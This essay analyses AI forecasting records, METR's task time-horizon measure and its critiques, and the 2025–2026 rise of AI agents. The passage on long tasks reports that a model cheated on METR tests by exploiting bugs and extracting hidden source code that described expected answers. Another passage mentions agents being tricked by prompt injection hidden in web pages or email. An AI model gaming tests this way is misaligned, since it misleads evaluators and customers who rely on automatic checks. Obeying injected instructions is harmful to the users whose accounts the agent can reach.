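### An expert panel that also acts as the judge

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The panel is more representative of expert opinion than AI Digest's readers are, and its forecasts of AI performance have been more cautious.

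In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, matching the forecast for 2030. Because the forecast was for the best score, the 2026 result cannot now be lower than 33%.

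The jump in ability was probably smaller than the jump in the score. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, luck also matters. A model that could solve 15% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in sixteen, and because the forecast was of the best score, every new model was another chance for a lucky result. The experts were still wrong, but their error is weaker evidence about their understanding of AI than the percentages suggest.

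In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median and 18 minutes short of the experts'. The question stays open until the end of 2026, but the final figure cannot be lower than this result.

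Some of the panel's longer-range questions have no external test. The institute defines human-level AI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional who is better than about nine in ten of their peers, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question about human-level AI resolves when more than half of the panel's members agree that such a system exists. A similar question in the 2022 tournament depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

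The argument for such questions is that nobody has a better test. Any fixed list of tasks might turn out to be too easy or irrelevant, and a group of informed people can consider things that the question's writers didn't foresee. But panellists then have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. The panel's membership may also change. The institute planned to run the panel until 2028, while the median expert forecast for human-level AI is 2050.

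The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030 and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually say that each had come closest to the truth. It first reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the experts' probability that it would happen. Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panellist who is certain that the panel will split 70 to 30 in favour of the moderate scenario over the rapid one should answer 30% for the rapid scenario, even though she thinks it has no chance of winning the vote. The critics were right, and the institute changed its wording.

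The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance under that assumption must reach 62.5%. The experts' median answers put this conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% around 2057. This date is approximate because median answers to separate questions don't describe any one person's forecast.

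### The State of AI Report's own grades

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. It has graded 69 predictions since 2018, 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses.

That is a success rate of 48% if partial hits count as misses and 67% if they count as full hits. How partial hits are counted has begun to matter more, because half of the ten predictions from 2025 were graded as partial, compared with 8 of the 59 before that. The authors grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for each verdict and don't edit the original wording, so outsiders can check the grades.

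A hit rate of about half would be poor for easy predictions and excellent for very unlikely ones. The authors argue, plausibly, that most of their predictions were unlikely, such as one that a particular acquisition would collapse. But they attach no probabilities, so nobody can calculate their calibration or a Brier score, which makes their record hard to compare with those of the contests. Sarma and colleagues at RAND list a broader lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the main weaknesses of forecasting about human-level AI.

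The State of AI Report attributes most of its failed predictions to timing. In 2023, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It graded this as a miss and does not ask for the grade to be changed, although the prediction later came true. Other misses were about money and markets. The report expected investment in humanoid robots to decline in 2025, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion, according to the report's scorecard.

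The AI Digest respondents forecast test scores more accurately than commercial results, but the State of AI predictions show no such pattern. In the editions up to 2024, predictions about products, adoption and company behaviour scored 75%, counting partial hits as half, and those about research scored 63%. With only ten predictions in the first group and 16 in the second, the difference could be chance, but it is a reason not to conclude from one survey that commercial results are always harder to forecast.

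### Impressive early, useful late

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, and more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it much later. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports him, except for its revenue result.

The first half of the claim fits the survey well. Respondents mostly expected human-level AI soon, and their benchmark forecasts were about right or too low, except on SWE-bench Verified. The survey can't properly test the second half because it had hardly any sceptics: nine in ten respondents expected human-level AI by 2040. Also, only its revenue question bears on usefulness, since people can find AI useful without thinking it the country's biggest problem. AI revenue was much higher than even the optimists had predicted.

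Revenue is evidence of usefulness that a high test score doesn't provide, because customers chose to pay for these systems when they could have kept working as before. It can also indicate where the systems became useful. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project argued that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity" and cited the annualized revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had passed $2.5 billion by early February.

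But revenue measures what customers spent, not what they gained. Suppose the building-supplies wholesaler pays $200 a month for software that matches invoices. The software company's revenue is the same whether the clerk saves 30 hours a month or has gone back to matching invoices by hand and nobody has cancelled the subscription. Revenue reflects the difference only when the contract comes up for renewal. When revenue grows 4.8-fold in a year, nearly four fifths of the latest figure is spending that didn't exist a year earlier, so much of it has not yet come up for a yearly renewal. Some of the rest may come from start-ups that spend their investors' money on AI models before they have useful products.

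Revenue can also understate usefulness. It leaves out people on free plans, and a customer who saves $1,000 of work with a $20 subscription adds only $20. When the price of using a model falls, people can get much more work out of AI while paying the same. So the $30.4 billion is strong evidence that demand grew faster than optimists expected, but only moderate evidence that usefulness did. It counts against the second half of Patel's claim but doesn't refute it, because he could be wrong about programming, where much of the spending is easy to explain, and right about most other office work.

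Cotra's forecasts for 2026 allow a more direct comparison. In January she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She graded the forecasts in August, with the help of two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Area | 80% task | Position in August | 20% task | Position in August |
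|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game | Not done |
| Practical arrangements | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Making games | Make a poor but playable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
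| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

Cotra's probabilities implied about five successes by the end of December, and AI had two clear ones and a probable third by mid-August. She judged that progress across the whole list was 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead, as several systems got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions. The journal task is in dispute. When Cotra posted about it on X, several people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper.

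The event-planning tasks were only roughly on schedule. Cotra thought every part of organising a birthday party seemed within reach, but she knew of no documented case of AI doing it from start to finish. It might also take more setup and computing than a party is worth, which would make the task feasible but not practically useful. Organising a wedding was much further off, and she expected poor reliability and judgement to be the main obstacles. Of the tasks on the list, these two most resemble ordinary office work because they involve chasing suppliers and keeping to a budget, so the results give some support to Patel's view. However, they are only two tasks, and Cotra chose and graded them herself.

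Her 2025 forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Her median for the three companies' combined annualized revenue in December 2026 is $110 billion, with a 20% chance that it is below $60 billion and a 20% chance that it is above $300 billion. AI Digest's survey for 2026 includes revenue again and adds a question on uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI than without it. Uplift is a much better measure of usefulness, provided someone can measure it reliably.

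## The trend in how long a task AI agents can complete

METR designed its time horizon to express AI progress in a more familiar unit than benchmark scores, which give an employer little idea of what work an AI system could take over. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The AI Futures Project has called METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, because forecasters can extend the trend in past horizons to estimate when agents might do a month's work alone.

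### How METR measures the horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR first timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on tasks lasting from one second to 30 hours. The professionals had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR defined the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. Its researchers had to estimate the time for 21 of the roughly 170 tasks.

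| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Say which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast | 8 hours |

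METR then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task, and software marked each run as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fitted a curve to each agent's results. If the agent's 50% horizon is *h*, its estimated chance of completing a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h* and 80% when *t* equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), a formula from METR's note on its statistical methods (METR, 2026). With a typical β of 0.86, an agent with a 60-minute horizon completes 12-minute tasks 80% of the time and five-hour tasks 20% of the time.

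The time horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, not how long they take the agent. A 12-hour horizon means the agent completes half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, even if it needs only 20 minutes for each.

### The extrapolation of March 2025

The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, a model METR added in a revision of the paper. On average it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR trusted this rate more than the horizon of any single model, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together. Part of the growth came from agents adapting better to their mistakes. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of the 31 failed runs METR examined, while the later model o1 did so in 2 of 32.

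METR extrapolated the trend to a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Its central estimate was that AI would reach this horizon in mid-2029. The 80% interval starts in mid-2028 and ends in mid-2030 in one part of the paper and mid-2031 in another. This interval covers only noise in the data, but most of METR's uncertainty was about whether the trend would continue and whether it would hold for real work. Using only the seven models from 2024 and 2025 moved the date to around 2027, but METR had little confidence in a trend based on so few models.

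Many readers took the paper as confirmation that AI would replace most office workers within five years. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, published by Second Thoughts in May 2025, objected that the study had little to do with that question and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and fellow AI researcher Ernest Davis praised the care put into the tasks but thought the graph's premise was flawed. They ridiculed a claim circulating on social media that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy intellectual tasks of over an hour.

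### Twelve hours instead of three

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and METR's January 2026 figures put its horizon at 60 minutes. If the horizon had then doubled every 207 days, it would have reached about 190 minutes by 5 February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that day, and METR's figure for it is 11 hours 59 minutes, nearly four times the projection. The fastest rate in the paper's confidence interval would have given 254 minutes.

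The two measurements are not strictly comparable. METR had mistakenly included a penalty term in its curve-fitting, and correcting this in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR had first put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. The 60-minute figure dates from before the correction, but the error is too small to explain a fourfold difference.

The figure for Opus 4.6 is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end is well above 190 minutes, so the horizon very probably grew faster than METR's main extrapolation predicted. The paper also gives a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models alone, which would have produced a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, just inside the interval.

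Later estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on where the trend line starts. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged test of 228 tasks, and calculated the doubling time from three starting points. The last column of the table extrapolates from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours using each doubling time.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | 50% horizon reaches a month of work |
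|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, 2025 paper | 207 days | 3.4-fold | April 2028 |
| Since 2019, Time Horizon 1.1 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | June 2027 |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |

The choice of starting point therefore changes the date by more than a year. Two other estimates from 2026 are close to the rate since 2023. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* used 4 to 4.5 months.

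The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, it found a doubling time of only about 70 days. METR suspected that the people who estimated task lengths had underestimated the easiest tasks, which would exaggerate the growth.

Some of the apparent speed of progress since 2023 may come from treating each doubling of the time a task takes a human as an equal step in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data without this assumption. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold gains.

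*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and that o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024. A doubling time calculated from 2023 or early 2024 therefore includes the easy stretch. But the rise from one hour to twelve hours came after that stretch, so it doesn't explain why METR's extrapolation was too low. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth has been exponential.

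### Success half the time

METR's result for Mythos alarmed many people online in May 2026. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI.

The 80% horizon is a partial answer. In the 2025 paper, it doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. If it stays about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, agents will reach 80% success on tasks of a given length 2.3 doublings after they reach 50%. That is a delay of about 16 months at the old pace, or nine months if the horizon doubles every four months. A higher standard would then postpone the date without changing the trend.

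The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may not stay fivefold. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes, about 1/14 of its 50% horizon at the time, although the mistaken penalty term may have distorted the ratio. Even an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs. If METR's curve holds at the extremes and β is 0.86, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, or less than four minutes for a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon. METR has too few tasks to check this.

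### Tidy tasks and real work

METR scores all of its tasks automatically, so they include only work that software can check. Ord notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best on this kind of task. Agents may therefore be improving faster on METR's tests than on work that a person has to judge.

The tasks also come with unusually clear instructions. One of the longest, which took people an average of 23 hours 37 minutes, is to write code that processes payments and avoids duplicates across time zones and currencies. Its specification is 3,000 words long, according to Marcus and Davis. In an ordinary company, finding out what to specify would be a large part of the work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against, and that few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. He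 concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers.

METR tested part of this objection by rating its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is some evidence that the trend extends beyond tidy work, though even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

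Human time also depends on which humans METR times. Witkin criticises the human sample as small and biased. In an experiment by METR on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, a maintainer would need between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes to do what takes a contractor 12 hours. An employer who reads "12 hours" as a day and a half of an experienced employee's work could greatly overestimate what an agent can do.

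Results from real work are lower than those on METR's test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents on the company's research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. On METR's test, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete about three quarters of tasks that take a person two to four hours.

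The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from these data that OpenAI's agents have an 80% horizon of only about 16 minutes, even after he allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He puts Google's at about 9 minutes. He calculates that projections based on METR's results are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, more than the roughly tenfold gap he would expect from the difference between experts and general programmers. But METR had not measured these models' horizons directly, so the projections were converted from their scores on a broader capability index, and that conversion may account for some of the gap.

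Naam's further claim that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the trend depends on the success rate used. METR's formula, applied to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling time of five months, fairly close to the recent trend on METR's test. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are rough, particularly at 80%, because they come from tasks of two hours or more. They suggest that agents' ability to finish long tasks occasionally has improved much faster than their ability to finish short ones reliably, which often matters more for practical usefulness.

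Success rates also leave out cost. In July 2026, METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and human workers achieve the same improvement (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). Below that budget, AI achieves more for the same money. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 of human work. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made meaningful progress, with gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The result is not a general price comparison, because METR considers the human cost very uncertain and the contest is a single task that experts had already worked on for almost two years.

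### Running out of long tasks

To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can complete and harder ones that it cannot. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged test as nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the top of its range is 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

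More long tasks would help, but timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. In the 2025 paper, only about half of the human attempts on the longer sets of tasks succeeded, so getting two successful times for each task could take nearly twice as many hours.

Cheating makes the shortage of long tasks worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

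The horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these runs. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. If the horizon doubles every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so a few disputed runs can change the estimate greatly. METR does not consider any of the values reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, though METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Cheating also makes an agent less useful, because a customer who relies on automatic checks may accept work that passes them without doing the job.

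METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented evidence on whether public models can speed up AI research. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

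### What the trend got right

Defenders of the measure can fairly reply that its trend predicted the direction of progress and roughly its speed, when many forecasters expected less. Critics in 2025 had good reasons to doubt that METR's tasks represented real work, but anyone who expected progress on those tasks to level off was wrong. Progress was faster than even METR's main extrapolation.

Even forecasters who trusted the trend underestimated how fast the horizon would grow. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. Her forecast was deliberately above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered her forecast much too conservative, although she didn't take the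 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. In May, METR put Mythos at 16 hours or more, and the model's 80% horizon came close to the expert panel's year-end median. Cotra now works at METR, so she isn't a neutral judge of the measure, but her forecast was public and numerical.

This success is good evidence that the horizon tracks a real and fast-growing ability, but it doesn't show how long the horizon must be for that ability to become useful. When programmers began to report a marked change in coding agents in late 2025, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The 2025 graph gave no reason to expect that change at five hours rather than at one or fifty.

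## The prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Two months before METR published its first graph of time horizons, the heads of several AI companies had named 2025 as the year when agents would start to do people's jobs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Reflections* (Altman, 2025) that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The first half of this forecast is hedged with "may" and "first", and a handful of working agents would satisfy it. The second half is much more demanding, because companies would have to produce noticeably more or better work. Altman didn't explain how he arrived at the year.

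Other executives hedged less. At Davos that January, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would go from being very smart to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out online forms and booking restaurants. He later added, "We're going to be able to do that, no question," according to The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025* (2025). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Financial Times he thought 2025 would be the year AI could do what a PhD student or an early-career professional can, as Marcus (2025) recalls in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*. Marc Benioff of Salesforce promised a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

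The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote the New Yorker article and a follow-up, *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*. He thinks the industry had some reason for optimism, because agents were becoming good at multi-step programming tasks and it seemed natural that the skill would carry over to other work.

Gary Marcus published nearly the opposite forecast on 1 January 2025. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he had "high confidence" that agents would be "endlessly hyped" but "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". He was equally confident that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and had medium confidence that companies would remain tentative about using AI in earnest. His main reason was that language models make things up, a problem for which he saw no principled solution. This is more likely to happen at some point in a task with many steps.

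Agents had disappointed people before. In spring 2023, programmers rushed to try AutoGPT, a free program that let GPT-4 break a goal into smaller tasks and work through them by itself. It often repeated the same steps without making progress, and most of the excitement soon faded.

An even earlier attempt failed for a different reason. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, worked there on agents that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, a project he called "way too early" in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. An agent that learns by trial and error has to succeed occasionally to learn anything, but one that presses keys at random almost never completes a task on a website. Developers now start with a language model, which has already learned a good deal about what forms and buttons are for.

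### Agents that use a browser or a desktop

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that clicks and types in a web browser. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which had its own virtual computer and could read websites, download a file, edit it by running commands, and look up the user's calendar. OpenAI warned at the launch that the agent could still make mistakes, and that letting it use websites where the user was logged in created new risks.

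Some of the mistakes were basic. Newport describes the agent spending 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. An office worker who commented on Marcus's article asked the agent to write the kind of report he wrote for a living. It returned a mangled document with outdated information and gibberish footnotes, and the best passages were close copies of his company's existing research. Agents failed 70% of the time on some tasks in AgentCompany, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark.

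Agents were also easy to trick, because an agent may follow instructions hidden in a web page or email it reads. In a large test that Marcus cites, 1.45% of attacks succeeded against even the most secure system. That rate is high for an agent with access to someone's email and bank account, because an attacker can try thousands of times at almost no cost.

People tried ChatGPT agent and mostly stopped using it. Weekly use peaked around the launch at four million paying subscribers, about 11% of the total, according to The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI’s Year of Agents?*. A few months later, it had fallen below one million, or under 3%. These figures come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the project. OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. The peak exceeded that share among subscribers but was only 0.6% of the 680 million people who used ChatGPT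 each week. OpenAI also halved the revenue it expected from selling agents in 2025, to $1.4 billion.

The same source said that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that the agent was slow and unreliable, and that some subscribers didn't know it existed. OpenAI turned to specialised agents whose purpose was easier to understand, such as one for product research.

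Test scores gave no warning of this, as the record on the desktop benchmark OSWorld climbed to about 73% during 2025.

An agent can score well on such tasks and still be useless for them. Suppose a task takes *t* minutes by hand. A user with an agent spends *s* minutes describing the task and checking the result, then does it by hand if the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average time is *s* + (1 − *p*)*t*, so the agent saves time only if *s* is less than *pt*. For a restaurant booking that takes four minutes, a 73% success rate leaves the user less than three minutes to write the request, wait for any questions and check the date, the time and the number of guests. An unnoticed error could far outweigh the minute or two the agent might save.

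An agent that succeeds only half the time can be much more useful on a longer task. On a five-hour programming job, it saves time on average if describing the job and checking the result take less than two and a half hours. Some executives used bookings and forms as their examples, but even a good agent saves little time on those tasks.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer office tasks. It divides a request into steps, can work on it for hours, produces spreadsheets, slides and documents, and can operate desktop software. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI said that ChatGPT Work and its coding agent, Codex, had 10 million weekly users between them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). Codex alone had about eight million by the middle of the month, which leaves roughly two million people who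 used only ChatGPT Work, or fewer if Codex kept growing. Its predecessor, ChatGPT agent, had twice as many users at its peak and then lost three quarters of them. The early numbers for ChatGPT Work are therefore poor evidence that people will keep using it.

Finance teams at early customers, which OpenAI says include Virgin Atlantic and Nvidia, use the tools to collect data, reconcile figures and build month-end presentations. These tasks suit agents better than restaurant bookings do, and they are close to the work of the invoice clerk in the first section's example. But OpenAI's list of customers doesn't show how much time the tools save once staff have checked the output.

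Weil's kind of errand has made less progress, judging by Cotra's birthday-party task, which was still unsettled in August 2026.

### Coding agents in 2025

A coding agent writes code, runs it, checks the result and tries again. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex and Google's Jules followed in May, and they let a programmer describe a task, do something else and come back to a proposed change. By 2 December, Anthropic put Claude Code's annualized revenue at $1 billion, according to *2025* (Willison, 2025), a review of the year by Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django who blogs about language models.

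Willison predicted at the start of 2025 that agents were "not going to happen". He thought nobody would solve their gullibility, and that replacing staff with language models was science fiction. In December he judged himself half right. Nobody had built an assistant that does whatever its owner asks, but agents for coding and for searching the web had become "extraordinarily useful".

Programming suited agents partly because software can check code automatically. As Willison said in LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026), "It either compiles or it doesn't." These checks make code well suited to reinforcement learning and help the agent notice its errors while it works. A cloud agent also runs on a separate computer, so it can't delete files on the user's own. A browser agent has to act in real accounts, where no test shows that it has booked the wrong date.

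Experts still disagreed in October 2025 about whether agents had joined the workforce. Karpathy told Patel that this would be the "decade of agents" and that the industry was over-predicting. He was thinking of an agent as an employee or an intern, and said current ones "just don't work" in that role because they couldn't remember what people told them, use a computer properly or reason well enough. He expected these problems to take about ten years to fix, an intuition he based on some 15 years of watching predictions about AI.

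Fortune (2025) reported this for employees worried that agents could take their jobs. But Karpathy also said in the interview that he used Claude and Codex every day and found them "extremely impressive". In a post about the interview, Willison (2025) pointed out that he and Karpathy were using different definitions of "agent". Willison defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. He agreed that human replacements weren't coming in 2025, but by his definition, good coding agents were "here already".

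The disagreement was also about how well agents worked. Karpathy had recently written a program called nanochat and found coding agents "net unhelpful" for it. They were good at routine code that has many examples on the internet, but his program was unusual, and they kept handling it as if it were ordinary code.

### The claimed inflection point

Several new models came out within a month at the end of the year. OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for long programming tasks, a week later. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

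On 4 January 2026, Willison (2026) called GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 an inflection point, where models get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". He thought much harder coding problems had suddenly become possible to solve. Martin Fowler, who has written about software design for decades, agreed in *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) and gave most of the credit to Opus 4.5 together with Claude Code. Both dated GPT-5.2 to November, though Willison gave the correct month four days after his first post, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*. The mistake matters a little because the name "November inflection" suggests a more sudden change than a series of releases over a month.

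Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents too. In a statement that Willison (2026) reposted on 26 February, he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". He said the new models could get through large, long tasks without losing track of what they were doing. This differs from his verdict on nanochat, but it doesn't retract his forecast that agents able to do an employee's whole job would take a decade.

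By the definition in the first section, a capability inflection point starts from a small gain in measured ability. Whether the gain was small depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and the record at the end of the year was 80.9%, so the best agents' failure rate fell by only about a sixth. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another test of coding agents, the improvement was large for one autumn, from 42.8% for Sonnet 4.5 to the 58.1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

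SWE-bench may have missed much of the change because its tasks are fairly short. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long session fills that space. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to prune the record of its work when the space runs out, so that it could finish jobs that would previously have failed. Claude Code already did something similar. Willison told LeadDev he was most impressed that the new models could call tools for hours without getting worse.

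The first test of an inflection point in usefulness is whether people choose the new way of working when they could still use the old one. Many experienced programmers did. By 8 January, Willison wrote less than a tenth of his code by hand, and he said the same was true of many experts he knew. In *My personal tipping point*, a developer who blogs as levon003 (2026) dated the change to the week of 12 January, when agents first wrote most of his code. He felt "a strong sense of dread" about his job, so he had little reason to exaggerate.

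Adoption figures from companies are weaker evidence that workers choose to use AI, because some companies require it. LeadDev quotes the chief technology officer of Nordhealth, a software company, telling new engineering managers that "use of AI is now required". A programmer there who opens Claude Code every morning may just be following company policy.

People also gave AI work that they had not given it before, or that they had not done at all. Max Woolf, a sceptic whose account Willison (2026) collected, started with simple programs that gather information about YouTube videos and ended up having agents build a version of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, in another programming language. He had tried to make the models fail by giving them tasks that would have taken him months, but they kept getting them right. levon003 used agents for small conveniences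 that hadn't been worth the time to build, such as a friendlier menu for a tool his colleagues used.

Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, put prices on such work in the New York Times. He would have paid $25,000 to have his website rebuilt, and in 2021 he would have charged $350,000 to convert a friend's difficult data set. He did both with a $200-a-month subscription. The figures exaggerate the benefit, because his friend would presumably never have paid $350,000, and that price included testing and several months of a team's time. But they show that people now take on work that would once have been far too expensive.

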